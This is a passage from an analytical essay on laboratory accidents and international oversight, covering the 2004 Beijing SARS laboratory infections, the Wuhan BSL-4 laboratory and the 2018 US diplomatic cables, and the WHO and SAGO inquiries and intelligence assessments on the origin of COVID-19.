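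WHO nonetheless criticised the institute publicly, saying on 18 May that investigators had "serious concerns" about how and where its staff worked with the virus and stored it. It added that the exact cause might never be known, but by July the inquiry had a likely explanation. Staff had treated live virus with detergents in the institute's BSL-3 laboratory to kill it, and had then used it in an ordinary laboratory where all four infected workers were based. Nobody had tested whether the treatment worked. Viral genetic material from the student's mother closely matched a strain used in the ordinary laboratory. The student and the second researcher had not entered the BSL-3 laboratory that year, so the 2026 review is probably wrong to attribute all four infections to a BSL-3 laboratory. WHO's guidelines required BSL-3 for live virus, so they would not have stopped staff from using virus they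 believed was dead in an ordinary laboratory.

In its July statement on the inquiry, printed in Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004), WHO said that it had not received all the detailed information, that nobody had yet thoroughly assessed all the institute's practices, and that it could not fully exclude other causes. It also praised China for controlling the outbreak quickly, and recommended that countries set up laboratory accreditation and independent biosafety advisory bodies.

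On 1 July the Chinese government punished five senior officials over the outbreak (Zhang 2004, *Officials punished for SARS virus leak*). Li Liming, the director of the Chinese Center for Disease Control, and his deputy resigned. The ministry removed the institute's director, its deputy director and the head of its diarrhoea research department, where the infected workers had been based.

### Why no lasting dispute followed

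All three governments admitted early that a laboratory was the likely source, which left little room to accuse them of a cover-up. This probably mattered most for China, which had withheld information and denied the outbreak in the first months of the 2003 epidemic. A later WHO book sharply criticised it for that, according to Taipei Times (2006). In 2004, China notified WHO within a day of the nurse's positive test. The admission did not have to be complete, since WHO said publicly that it lacked some of the details and no foreign government seems to have objected.

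Outside experts gave other governments a source they could believe, although the experts' powers differed greatly between cases. In Singapore they led the inquiry, and the government published their findings in full. In Beijing they accompanied a Chinese inquiry and did not see everything. In Taipei they arrived after local investigators had announced a probable cause. The political outcome was the same each time, so a fully independent inquiry cannot have been essential. Perhaps it was enough that some respected foreigners had been inside and could say what still worried them.

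The facts were also unusually easy to establish. Everyone knew that these laboratories held the SARS virus, and the first patients worked in them. In Beijing, investigators could trace all seven patients from outside the institute back to the student through close contact, five of them by way of the nurse. A natural source was plausible, because four people in Guangdong province had caught SARS outside any laboratory that same winter. But two researchers from one institute had fallen ill within weeks of each other, and few people would have needed the Chinese government's word to suspect their workplace. WHO could therefore admit in May, without starting an argument about where the virus had come from, that it did not know exactly how it had escaped. The ease of establishing the facts seems to me a more convincing explanation than the quality of the inquiries.

 

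Relations between the governments may have helped as well. The US had staff on the Singapore panel. Its State Department distributed WHO's May statement on Beijing, including the praise for the Chinese authorities, under the headline *China's Latest SARS Outbreak Has Ended, U.N. Health Agency Says* (2004). Relations between Beijing and Taipei were much worse, and Beijing could have used an infection in a Taiwanese military laboratory as propaganda. Yet China Daily (2003), a state newspaper, quoted a WHO spokesman saying that Taiwan had reported its case in an "appropriately timely" way. One article is weak evidence, but it suggests that an accident can pass without a public dispute even between governments that distrust each other.

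The small scale of the accidents may explain most of the outcome. One person died, and nobody caught the virus abroad. No foreign government had deaths to explain to its public or losses to demand compensation for. All the other favourable conditions were present to some degree in all three cases, so they cannot show whether early admission or outside experts would have prevented a dispute after a large outbreak.

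Openness helped limit the number of cases. Singapore could trace the Taiwanese officer's contacts at once because it learned of his infection the day he was diagnosed. Luck mattered too, especially in Beijing, where two infections went unnoticed in February and patients lay in open wards in April. If the student had taken a flight abroad instead of a train to Anhui, other governments might have pressed much harder for the information that WHO did not receive.

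## The Wuhan BSL-4 laboratory before the pandemic

China's first BSL-4 laboratory belongs to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. French specialists helped design it, Americans trained some of its technicians, and US diplomats sent cables to Washington about it in January and April 2018. Foreign governments therefore knew a fair amount about the laboratory before the pandemic, but they had no agreed way to raise a concern about it. After the January cable leaked in April 2020, people who accused the institute of letting the COVID-19 virus escape cited the cable's remarks about a shortage of trained staff.

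### How China and France built it

China decided to build the laboratory in 2003, during the SARS epidemic. The French prime minister, Jean-Pierre Raffarin, visited that April and the two countries agreed to cooperate on infectious diseases, according to *Summary on China's Bio-safety Protection Level 4 (P4) laboratory*. Ping Chen, an official of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), wrote these notes after touring the building in about October 2017. The infections at a Beijing institute in 2004 gave China another reason to want better containment. China's partner was the Jean Mérieux BSL-4 laboratory in Lyon. Construction took 11 years, cost $44 million and ended on 31 January 2015, according to the first of the two cables, the U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory* (2018).

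The building has four floors. The rooms for experiments and animals are on the second, above the water treatment plant and below the ducts and air filters. The laboratory stands in a new development zone, which according to Chen was about an hour's drive from the campus where the institute then had its other laboratories.

Several Chinese bodies had to approve the laboratory before it could operate. The China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment accredited it in February 2017, two years after it was completed, a delay the embassy did not consider unusually long. The national health commission then did its own assessment, and on 17 January 2018 the Wuhan Institute of Virology announced in *Top-level biosafety lab begins work* (2018) that the laboratory was in operation. The institute also needed the commission's permission for each dangerous pathogen it wanted to study.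 These requirements were fairly demanding on paper, but no international rule obliged either body to show its findings to another government.

France had expected to see the results for itself by sending 50 senior researchers to work in the laboratory between 2017 and 2022, according to an internal State Department chronology (2024) that summarises reports in The Times and Le Figaro. They never went because, French officials said, the Chinese side had come to dominate the arrangements. Alain Mérieux, the French industrialist who co-chaired the committee in charge of the project, resigned in 2015. French military officers and scientists had reportedly opposed the plan as early as 2004, but President Jacques Chirac overruled them.

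The newspapers published these accounts after the pandemic began, when anyone connected with the project had reason to distance themselves from it. But the April 2018 cable supports their main point. Institute officials told the American diplomats that France had supplied the design and much of the technology, but that China had paid for everything and had run the laboratory alone since a "handover" ceremony in 2016. A US official quoted that passage in an e-mail released by the State Department (2024).

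How much training France provided is less clear. The technician who showed Chen round told her that the staff had to learn "everything from zero", with help from scientists who had worked in BSL-4 laboratories abroad. She understood from him that the Lyon laboratory did not teach them how to operate the facility. But in the April cable, which CNN quoted when it was released, a French official said that French experts had given guidance and biosafety training and would continue to do so. Both accounts may be true, since French experts could have taught biosafety without supervising the staff for months in pressurised suits.

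Fifty French scientists working there for five years would have learned more about the laboratory's competence than any inspector could on a short visit. But their access depended on China continuing to want them, and France seems to have had no recourse when the scientists did not go.

### What the diplomats reported in 2018

American access was uneven too. In December 2017 the US consulate in Wuhan reported that the institute had cancelled a meeting to prepare for the consul general's visit to the BSL-4 laboratory, according to Suryanarayanan, a researcher at the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know. The embassy sent its first cable on 19 January 2018, two days after the institute announced that work had begun. Parts of the cable closely match Chen's notes, so the diplomats probably drew on both her tour and their own conversations.

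The diplomats reported that the laboratory had "a serious shortage of appropriately trained technicians and investigators needed to safely operate" it. The State Department blacked out the source's name in the released text, but the leaked version attributes the information to scientists at the institute. The diplomats' hosts had told them about the problem rather than hiding it, and said they would welcome more help from the US and international organisations in writing operating procedures and training courses.

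The rest of the cable suggests that the laboratory was not doing very much, although the sentence on its own could mean that dangerous experiments were understaffed. In their summary, the diplomats wrote that the shortage limited the laboratory's productivity. They described no accident, leak or unsafe practice, and it would have been surprising for a country's first BSL-4 laboratory to have a full, experienced staff in its opening week.

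The diplomats also complained that Chinese rules obstructed research. The health commission had approved work on Ebola virus, Nipah virus and a strain of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus, but the government would not let the institute import Ebola virus. Scientists there did not know how the commission chose which viruses to allow. The diplomats called the process "opaque" and wrote that, as long as it continued, China's commitment to controlling infectious disease would remain in doubt.

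The State Department at first withheld several passages of the cable. U.S. Right to Know's *Wuhan lab denied BSL4 access for SARS work without clear reasoning* later described them from a full copy. According to one passage, the commission had refused to let Shi Zhengli, the institute's leading coronavirus researcher, use the BSL-4 laboratory for work on the SARS virus, and had given no reason. Two American biologists told U.S. Right to Know that the request implied unusually risky experiments, because scientists normally handle SARS virus at BSL-3. That is possible, but the cable does not describe the experiments she planned. She may have wanted to use monkeys, which the institute's BSL-3 laboratories could not accommodate. Shi later gave that limitation as the reason for studying the COVID-19 virus at BSL-4.

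The diplomats wrote favourably about the coronavirus research itself. Shi's team had spent five years sampling bats in Yunnan province and had found viruses in a single cave that together contained all the genetic building blocks of the SARS virus. Some could attach to ACE2, the molecule the SARS virus uses to enter human cells. The diplomats concluded that such viruses could probably pass from bats to people and that it was therefore critical to keep monitoring them. They described a danger from viruses in the caves and presented the institute's research as part of the answer to it.

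In another withheld passage, they judged that China was "likely to need additional technical assistance and advice from the international community". The institute had asked for some of this help to come from the US.

On 27 March 2018 the embassy's science counsellor, Rick Switzer, and the consul general in Wuhan, Jamison Fouss, visited the institute and met Shi, who was also deputy director of the BSL-4 laboratory. The April cable followed. Its account of the French handover contains nothing alarming, and neither does its report that experts from Galveston, Texas, had trained Wuhan technicians in laboratory management and maintenance and that the institute would invite Galveston scientists to do research there.

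### Washington's response and what else foreigners knew

The US government provided no extra assistance in response to the cables, according to *State Department cables warned of safety issues at Wuhan lab* (Rogin, 2020), the Washington Post column that made them public. Its main training programme had already lapsed. The Galveston National Laboratory, which has its own BSL-4 laboratory, had trained staff from Wuhan and other Chinese laboratories since 2013 with Pentagon money. This ended in 2016, according to the State Department's chronology, when the money ran out and nobody replaced it. Yet in January 2018 the diplomats wrote that Galveston was "reportedly" helping to train the technicians and might ease the shortage over time. Either some training continued by other means or the embassy did not know that the programme had stopped. Renewing it would have been an obvious and fairly cheap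 response, but it is unclear whether anyone in Washington considered it.

Other American links with the institute continued. From 2014 the US National Institutes of Health funded research on the risk from bat coronaviruses through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that worked with Shi. The US aid agency, USAID, helped pay for the Yunnan study. Documents in U.S. Right to Know's *State Department, USAID endorsed novel virus project with China* show that USAID and the State Department backed a plan to catalogue the world's animal viruses with China, partly in the hope of learning about Chinese investments abroad in infectious disease. These links gave American scientists and officials regular contact with the institute, but any records that the funders could request concerned the projects they were paying for, not the institute as a whole.

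Scientists abroad could also read the institute's papers. In 2015 Shi's group and American colleagues published an experiment in which they put the spike protein of a bat coronavirus, the part that attaches to cells, onto a SARS virus adapted to mice. The resulting virus grew well in human airway cells. A virologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris told Nature that nobody could predict what would happen if it escaped. The dispute over whether such research was worth the risk was public more than four years before the pandemic.

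The diplomats sent home their concern about staffing under a "sensitive" marking, but the director of the BSL-4 laboratory, Yuan Zhiming, published similar criticism in 2019. He wrote in an article on China's high-containment laboratories that most of them lacked specialised biosafety managers. He also wanted stronger rules for authorising research and managing pathogens.

Outsiders had no right to see the incident logs, maintenance and training records, or accreditation reports that would have let them judge how serious these problems were. The US had encouraged China to invite a Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary WHO review, but China had only sent observers to other countries' reviews. Until 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had supported yearly quality assessments of laboratories in the Chinese CDC's network, but the Wuhan institute was not part of that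 network.

Outsiders also could not check what was in the freezers. Shi's team had collected more than 20,000 samples from bat colonies, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet the scientist at the center of the covid lab leak controversy* (2022). U.S. Right to Know's *State Department cables* recounts that the institute closed its coronavirus database to the public in September 2019 and later took it offline. After the pandemic began, Shi said that 2,007 samples had tested positive for a coronavirus and that her team had grown only three live SARS-related viruses from bats. Other governments had no independent inventory to compare with her figures.

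### The biosafety levels of the coronavirus work

Shi's group did most of its coronavirus research, the work at the centre of the later dispute, in laboratories with lower containment than the BSL-4 laboratory described in the cables. In her 2020 *Reply to Science Magazine*, she said that her group worked on coronaviruses at BSL-2 or BSL-3. The institute used the BSL-4 laboratory to train researchers with coronaviruses that cause little disease. In March 2018 its scientists also reported testing a disinfectant there on a bat coronavirus.

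According to U.S. Right to Know, the institute's biosafety committee let researchers handle bat coronaviruses at BSL-2, which lacks the inward airflow of BSL-3, unless they were infecting animals. Robert Kadlec, a former US health official who argues that the pandemic probably began with a laboratory accident, calls BSL-2 inappropriate for this work in *A Critical Review of COVID-19 Origins* (2024). He also writes that China had little national oversight of such research in 2019. The institute's critics reason that if a bat virus can attach to human cells in the same way as the SARS virus, a laboratory should handle it with the same precautions.

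Shi replied that the institute followed Chinese and international requirements. She said that a government-authorised third party tested its high-level laboratories every year and that no staff member had ever caught an infection there. Nobody had shown that these particular bat viruses made people ill, and laboratories elsewhere commonly used BSL-2 or BSL-3 for coronaviruses. WHO's manual left the decision to a local risk assessment. A foreign expert could have thought the institute's assessment poor, and many virologists would probably have agreed, but there was no binding rule that the institute could be said to have broken. The yearly tests Shi described covered facilities and equipment, which are only part of competence.

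An international inspectorate for BSL-4 laboratories would therefore have missed most of this work. Its inspectors would have gone to the new building, checked the suits and air filters, and perhaps confirmed the shortage of technicians. They would have had no reason to visit a BSL-2 room on the other campus. The yearly BWC declarations can also omit laboratories below BSL-4. An inspectorate would have had to choose laboratories by their pathogens and experiments, regardless of the biosafety level the host had assigned, to cover the work governments later argued about. That is a much larger task, and governments would find it more intrusive.

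Inspecting the BSL-4 laboratory might still have helped a little. Shi was its deputy director, and inspectors who returned every year would have known the people who also ran the coronavirus programme. They might have heard about the BSL-2 work in conversation, as the diplomats heard about the staff shortage. The diplomats came close to learning about that work themselves. In the January cable, they found it "interesting" that the institute could study SARS-like viruses from bats but lacked permission to study the SARS virus itself in the BSL-4 laboratory. They do not seem to have asked at what biosafety level the bat virus work was done.

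### How the cable became an accusation

In February 2020 the cables began to circulate again in Washington, where officials were debating whether the new virus had come from a laboratory. In early April, replying to the Chinese ambassador's call for cooperation, a US official said through the press that the government would appreciate a chance to work directly with Wuhan's virology laboratories (Firstpost, *U.S. official urges China to allow direct work with Wuhan labs*). The offer concerned research on the virus, and there was no established channel for asking about safety.

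Josh Rogin's column appeared on 14 April. He had obtained the January cable, and he reported accurately that the institute had asked for help and that there was no conclusive proof of an accident. But he also wrote that the diplomats had warned that the institute's work on bat coronaviruses risked causing a new SARS-like pandemic. The released text does not support this, since the diplomats wrote about the risk of transmission from bats. Rogin's unnamed sources told him that the cables were meant to raise an alarm about grave safety problems, and one called the January cable "a warning shot". The diplomats may have been more worried than they put in writing. A senior official also told Rogin that the cables were one more piece of evidence for a laboratory accident, but a staff shortage at a BSL-4 laboratory in January 2018 is very weak evidence about coronavirus work elsewhere in the institute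 in late 2019.

By May, President Donald Trump and his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, had said they had seen evidence linking the outbreak to a Wuhan laboratory. NDTV's *US Releases Internal Cable From 2018 On Concerns Over Wuhan Virus Lab* (2020) described their claims as unproven speculation set off by the leaked cables. The Washington Post sued for the cables, and the State Department released them in July with parts blacked out. For the three months before that, the public debate had relied on a journalist's extracts from a document few people could read in full.

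In 2018 the diplomats doubted the laboratory's competence in only one respect. Two years later, officials who suspected a hidden accident used the same sentence from the cable to question the institute's honesty. Nothing had happened in between to settle the original doubt. If the US had been able to raise it formally, the institute would have had to reply, perhaps with a plan for hiring and training, and someone would have checked a year later whether it had kept to the plan. By 2020 there would have been a record of either improvement or refusal. Instead, US officials had a description of the laboratory's first week, which could not show whether the staff shortage had ended or worsened by late 2019.

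A formal procedure would probably not have prevented the suspicion. The outbreak began in a city with a major centre for coronavirus research, and Rogin reported that many national security officials had long suspected one of Wuhan's laboratories. Even a complete and reassuring answer about BSL-4 staffing would have left the questions about BSL-2 open. But it would have removed one item from the case against the institute, and the exchange might have given the two sides some practice at asking and answering such questions before the pandemic raised the stakes.

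The leak also made candour riskier. Scientists in Wuhan had told American visitors about a weakness because they hoped for help with it. They got no new help, and their admission was used as evidence against them. In the week before the column appeared, the institute deleted the notice about the diplomats' March 2018 visit from its website. Laboratory directors elsewhere who followed the story had good reason to hide any shortage of trained staff from foreign delegations.

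## The inquiries into the origin of COVID-19

WHO has organised two inquiries into how the COVID-19 virus first infected people. A joint study with China reported in March 2021, and an international expert panel reported in 2022 and 2025. The panel concluded in 2025 that most of the available evidence points to an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the records needed to assess one. American and German intelligence agencies made their own assessments.

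### The joint WHO and China study of 2021

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked WHO to find the "zoonotic source" of the virus, meaning the animals it came from, and the route by which it reached people. The request did not mention laboratories. That July, WHO and China agreed terms of reference for short-term studies in Wuhan, with longer-term studies to follow. Chinese scientists would do the first studies, and a joint team would review them.

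According to the joint report published by WHO (2021), WHO staff chose ten foreign experts from volunteers and government nominees and gave China a chance to object. They sent China the list on 30 September 2020 and heard two weeks later that it had no objection. Seven more people from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health joined the ten. WHO had looked for specialists in epidemiology, data analysis, diagnostic testing, food safety and animal health, but not for anyone who could audit a laboratory's safety.

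The other 17 members were Chinese. Several came from the Wuhan and Hubei disease control centres, whose laboratories the team would visit, and others from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the parent body of the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Peter Daszak, the foreign expert who led the group on animals and the environment, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, which had paid for some of Shi Zhengli's coronavirus research at the institute. WHO reviewed the members' declared interests and decided that none compromised the work. All 34 members had an equal say and reached their conclusions jointly, so in practice the foreign experts could not include a finding that their Chinese colleagues rejected.

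The study in Wuhan lasted 28 days, from 14 January to 10 February 2021. The foreign members spent the first two weeks in quarantine and worked by video. They were under health monitoring for the last two weeks, and the two sides agreed on every visit in advance. The team went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology once, on 3 February. Reporters waiting outside timed the visit at about three and a half hours.

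WHO (2021) published a record of that visit in the annexes to the report. Yuan Zhiming showed the team round the BSL-4 laboratory, and Shi described her research on bat coronaviruses. The institute's director asked the visitors to support its application to become a WHO reference laboratory. The team asked some of the right questions, including about audits and staff health. In reply, the institute repeated Shi's 2020 assurances that there were yearly outside checks and that no workers had been infected. It said the audits had found no problems and all staff had tested negative for antibodies to the virus. The record mentions no audit report, incident log or health record that the visitors were allowed to read.

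The team's work plan had also listed access to databases of virus samples and sequences. Staff at the institute said that the missing database was a spreadsheet and that they had kept it offline after more than 3,000 cyber-attacks. Shi told the visitors that 2,481 samples had tested positive for coronaviruses. She gave the number as 2,007 on another occasion, but the two figures may well count different things.

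The joint team judged a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely" for several reasons. It knew of no laboratory that had held a close relative of the COVID-19 virus before December 2019. The three Wuhan laboratories that worked with coronaviruses had BSL-3 or BSL-4 facilities that the team considered well managed. These laboratories had reported no COVID-like illness among staff before the outbreak, and blood tests had found no sign of infection. On 2 December 2019, the city's disease control centre had moved its laboratory to a site near the Huanan seafood market, where many of the first known patients worked or shopped. The centre reported that the move had gone smoothly and that it had not been storing or studying bat viruses.

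Nearly all this information came from the laboratories under suspicion. The judgement about well-managed BSL-3 and BSL-4 facilities also did not cover BSL-2, the level at which Shi's group did some of its coronavirus work. The blood test results were less clear-cut than the summary implied. According to the annexes, one employee of the city's disease control centre had tested positive. Colleagues attributed the infection to a family member, which is plausible, but the team had no way to check.

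The team rated a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" without calculating a probability. It placed each hypothesis on a five-step scale that its report calls arbitrary. Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO food-safety scientist who led the foreign members, told reporters that they had debated until they reached a consensus, according to the news site Health Policy Watch. The team thought it likely to very likely that the virus had passed through an intermediate animal, and possible to likely that it had come directly from the original host. It rated frozen food, the explanation Chinese officials favoured, as "possible", even though it considered the chance of such contamination very low. It proposed further research on every hypothesis except a laboratory accident.

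In a documentary that the Danish broadcaster TV2 showed in August 2021, Ben Embarek said that Chinese members had not wanted the report to discuss a laboratory accident at all, and had agreed to include the possibility only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

On the day the report appeared, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, told member states that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation and that team members had described "the difficulties they encountered in accessing raw data" (McGregor, 2021, *WHO says its own report on COVID origin is inadequate*). The team had seen summaries and analyses of early cases, many prepared by Chinese scientists before it arrived, but could not freely reanalyse the underlying records.

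The US, the UK, Japan, Australia and ten other governments objected the same day in a joint statement, which the UK government published as *WHO-convened COVID-19 origins study*. They supported WHO's experts but complained that the study had started much too late and had lacked complete, original data and samples (Reuters, *U.S., 13 countries concerned WHO COVID-19 origin study was delayed, lacked access*). The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2021) replied that China had twice invited WHO experts in while it was still fighting the epidemic. Liang Wannian, who led the study's Chinese members, argued that confining the search to China would be a scientific misunderstanding, since nobody yet knew the source (quoted in The Diplomat, 2021).

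### The audits that China refused

On 15 July 2021 Tedros said publicly that there had been a "premature push" to dismiss a laboratory accident. He added that he had worked as a laboratory technician and that accidents happened. The next day he gave member states a plan for the second phase of the search. The plan included more work on wildlife and on the markets in and around Wuhan, and audits of the laboratories and research institutions in the area where the first known patients had fallen ill.

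China rejected the plan on 22 July. Zeng Yixin, deputy head of the National Health Commission, said at a press conference in Beijing that the plan disregarded common sense and showed arrogance towards science. He objected to WHO making a suspected breach of laboratory rules in China one of its research priorities. He argued that the joint study had already dealt with the question by calling a laboratory origin extremely unlikely, and that the next phase should look at other countries. Officials also said that no worker at the Wuhan institute had been infected, and cited patient privacy as a reason for not handing over raw data on early cases.

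China's argument from the joint study is circular, because the team reached its finding without seeing the laboratories' records, and China then used that finding as a reason not to show the records to anyone. WHO contributed to this problem by allowing a team that had no laboratory auditors and visited for only a few hours to give any verdict on the laboratories. A finding of "not assessed" would have been more accurate, and much harder for China to cite as a reason to withhold the records.

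China's complaint that WHO had singled it out is more persuasive. No rule required laboratories near the start of an outbreak to open their records, so the proposed audit looked like a response to American accusations, and to some extent it was. In 2004 China had let WHO investigators into the Beijing institute where workers caught SARS, but by then it had accepted that the laboratory was the probable source. In 2021 an audit might have exposed the government to blame for millions of deaths. A government can more easily accept an inspection that every country undergoes than one prompted by an accusation.

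### SAGO's reports of 2022 and 2025

WHO then moved the work to a standing panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), whose 27 members serve in a personal capacity. Its tasks are to design a general method for investigating new pathogens and to assess the evidence on COVID-19. At least six of its members had also been on the joint team, but the panel included biosafety specialists, among them Stuart Blacksell, lead author of the review of laboratory accidents discussed earlier.

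SAGO published preliminary findings on 9 June 2022. It recommended studies of both an animal and a laboratory origin. It asked for interviews with laboratory staff and reviews of laboratory inventories, safety records and sick leave. In a footnote, three members, from China, Russia and Brazil, disagreed with any further study of a laboratory accident because, they said, no new evidence had called the joint team's conclusion into question.

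WHO sent China requests based on these recommendations. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, SAGO's second report, published on 27 June 2025, reports that China refused the requests for further investigations, audits and staff interviews at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the city's disease control centre. SAGO received no audit files, health records or official documents on safety practices at either laboratory. It had only the spoken assurances that the institute had given in 2021, and it does not count the joint team's tour as a physical inspection.

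The panel wrote that "the weight of available evidence" suggests that the virus spread to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not say when or where this happened. It could neither confirm nor exclude a laboratory accident, and noted that nobody had presented evidence of one beyond speculation. It found no scientific support for the separate claim that scientists had deliberately altered the virus, but added that the biological data did not refute it.

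The panel judged only the "available" evidence. It could examine genetic sequences, market samples and the locations of patients' homes for an animal origin, but it had almost nothing to examine for a laboratory accident. SAGO's conclusion therefore shows that the published evidence favours an animal origin, but not how likely a laboratory accident is. China also withheld information that could have strengthened the case for an animal origin, so its silence is not evidence of an accident. WHO (2025) lists what it asked for and did not get: hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories. Chinese law forbids the sale of wildlife in such markets, so officials may have had reason to be embarrassed about the animals as well.

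Other governments were not forthcoming either. SAGO had no raw data from any source. WHO asked the US for the material behind its intelligence assessments, and the US did not provide it, even though American officials had rightly accused China of hiding data. Germany replied that its report was still in preparation. The independent panel could therefore read only what the governments had published, and found no new evidence in it. It also warned that political bias might have influenced some of the reports.

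Only 23 of the 27 members are listed as authors. The members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked WHO to leave their names off, and Carlos Morel of Brazil did the same and resigned two weeks before publication. The report gives no reasons for these withdrawals. María Guzmán of Cuba remained an author, but a footnote records that she opposed including the laboratory hypothesis. Her objection and the 2022 footnote concern whether to investigate a laboratory accident, and neither offers new evidence against one.

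In April 2025, two months before the report, the Chinese government published a white paper that declared the work on origins in China complete and attributed the outbreak there to frozen goods from abroad. SAGO disagreed that the work was complete and found no new evidence for the frozen-goods explanation. China also proposed that investigators do similar work in other countries, at laboratories that had studied coronaviruses. SAGO had recommended following up any evidence from laboratories elsewhere, so a reciprocal arrangement was possible, but none followed.

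### The intelligence assessments

The American agencies have given their conclusions separately, and some have changed them. In 2021 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, and four agencies favoured an animal origin. One agency favoured a laboratory incident, and three were undecided. By 2023 the Department of Energy had moved from undecided to favouring a laboratory incident, and the CIA did the same in January 2025. Officials said the CIA had reconsidered existing material, not received new intelligence. The agency continued to call both explanations plausible.

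In March 2025, the newspapers *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had assessed the origin of COVID-19 in 2020 and that two successive governments had kept the assessment secret.

| Body | Latest known judgement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural exposure to an infected animal (2021, unchanged in 2023) | Low |
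| FBI | Laboratory-associated incident (2021, unchanged in 2023) | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy | Laboratory-associated incident (2023) | Low |
| CIA | Research-related origin more likely than a natural one (January 2025) | Low |
| One other US agency | Undecided (2023) | – |
| Germany's BND | Laboratory accident (2020, reported in 2025) | 80 to 95 per cent likely |

The last column mixes two measures. The American confidence levels describe how good the evidence for a judgement is, with "low" generally meaning that it is scant or fragmentary, while the German figure is a probability. An agency could think an accident 90 per cent likely and still have low confidence in its reasoning.

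Counting the agencies on each side is not much use either, because they share much of their information, and the FBI and the Department of Energy reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Their points of agreement are more informative. All of them judged that the virus was not developed as a weapon, and almost all judged that it was not genetically engineered. In 2023 they reported no direct evidence that a safety incident had occurred at a Wuhan laboratory or that any laboratory there had held the virus before the pandemic. But they thought some of the institute's researchers had probably not taken adequate precautions. These assessments predate the documents that the US government released in June 2026.

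Members of the US Congress have also published several reports. Republican members and their staff mostly emphasised the laboratory hypothesis, while Democrats on the House committee concluded in 2024 that both explanations were plausible. SAGO reviewed these reports and found no new evidence in them of where the virus came from.

### The scientific evidence

Scientists were still arguing about the origin of COVID-19 in July 2026, when the release of former NIAID head Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries revived public interest (Carlson, 2026, in *Animal spillover?*). The published evidence is mostly about the Huanan market and the virus's genome.

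The case for an animal origin rests partly on precedent, since SARS passed to people from civets and MERS, a related disease, from camels. In the data given to the joint team, about a third of the patients who fell ill in December 2019 had been to the Huanan market. Later mapping by Worobey and colleagues found that an unexpectedly large share of the others lived near it. The market sold live animals that can catch the virus, including raccoon dogs and civets. Chinese investigators took 923 samples from the market's stalls, drains and equipment, and 73 tested positive. Foreign scientists later reanalysed the genetic data and found traces of raccoon dogs and other susceptible animals at stalls that also had positive samples. SAGO considers this the most compelling evidence for spread from animals.

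Early patients also carried two lineages of the virus, and investigators found both at the market. Pekar and colleagues argued in 2022 that the virus had probably jumped to people more than once, and work published in 2025 with more sequences supports that. Repeated jumps would be easier to explain by a shipment of infected animals to the market than by a laboratory accident, which would have had to happen twice or infect people with two lineages. The lineages differ by only two mutations, however, so critics think one may have evolved from the other in patients whom nobody tested.

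In another 2025 study, Havens and colleagues examined several viruses that had jumped to people, including the one that causes COVID-19, and found no sign of unusual selection just before the jump. An animal virus may therefore not need to adapt, in a laboratory or anywhere else, before it can spread in people. This is relevant to the suspicion that the COVID-19 virus spread too well among people to have come straight from an animal.

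The main weakness of this case is that nobody has found an infected animal. In early 2004, Chinese officials tested 18 civets and raccoon dogs at a market in Guangdong and found the SARS virus in 14. In 2020, investigators tested samples from 457 animals at the Huanan market. All were negative, but few came from the species most likely to carry the virus, and traders had probably removed many of those animals before the sampling. A larger study of almost 2,000 game animals included only 95 raccoon dogs, and most of its animals came from the wild rather than from the farms that supplied markets. Early on, doctors also used links to the market to identify patients, which may have exaggerated its role. Even if the market spread the disease, an infected person could have brought it there.

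The case for a laboratory accident is largely circumstantial. The closest known relatives of the virus come from bats in Yunnan and Laos, far from Wuhan, but the Wuhan institute had brought back thousands of bat samples, including the one containing RaTG13, which is 96.1 per cent identical to the COVID-19 virus. Its scientists had also been combining parts of different bat viruses. During the 2021 visit, they said they had begun testing these hybrids in 2018 on mice carrying the human ACE2 receptor and had not finished when the outbreak began. They did some of their work at BSL-2. A 2021 US State Department fact sheet said that several of the institute's researchers had fallen ill in autumn 2019 with symptoms consistent with either COVID-19 or ordinary seasonal illness.

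Proponents also point to the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the spike protein that helps the virus enter human cells. None of its known close relatives has one. Scientists have inserted such sites into coronaviruses since 2006. In 2018 EcoHealth Alliance asked an American defence agency to fund a project with the Wuhan institute and other partners that included inserting them into bat viruses, but the agency declined.

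SAGO answers that cleavage sites occur naturally in more distant coronaviruses, and that coronaviruses often exchange pieces of their genomes. Bat viruses from Laos, described in 2022, have a receptor-binding region almost identical to that of the COVID-19 virus, so at least that feature can arise naturally. The closest known virus, also from Laos, is only 96.8 per cent identical to the COVID-19 virus, whereas a direct parent would probably be more than 99 per cent identical. RaTG13 is also much too distant to be the parent, and staff said they had never grown it. The main weakness of the laboratory case is that nobody has shown that any laboratory had the COVID-19 virus before the outbreak, just as the main weakness of the natural-origin case is that nobody has identified the animal source.

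Two pieces of indirect evidence fit either explanation. On the joint team's recommendation, Chinese scientists tested 43,850 blood samples donated in Wuhan before 2020 and found no antibodies to the virus, which suggests the virus was not widespread before December. Estimates from viral genomes put the first infection in mid-to-late November, give or take several weeks.

The dispute over safety levels has continued. In 2025, scientists from the Wuhan institute described a newly found bat coronavirus that can also use the human ACE2 receptor. They had isolated it and tested it on cells in what they called a "BSL-2 plus" laboratory, with the approval of the institute's biosafety committee. In response, SAGO advised governments to consider placing such viruses in a higher risk group.

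### The missing records

SAGO still wants an independent review of the Wuhan laboratories, covering their research in the years before the outbreak, their safety practices at the end of 2019 and the health of their staff. Some records would be much more informative than others:

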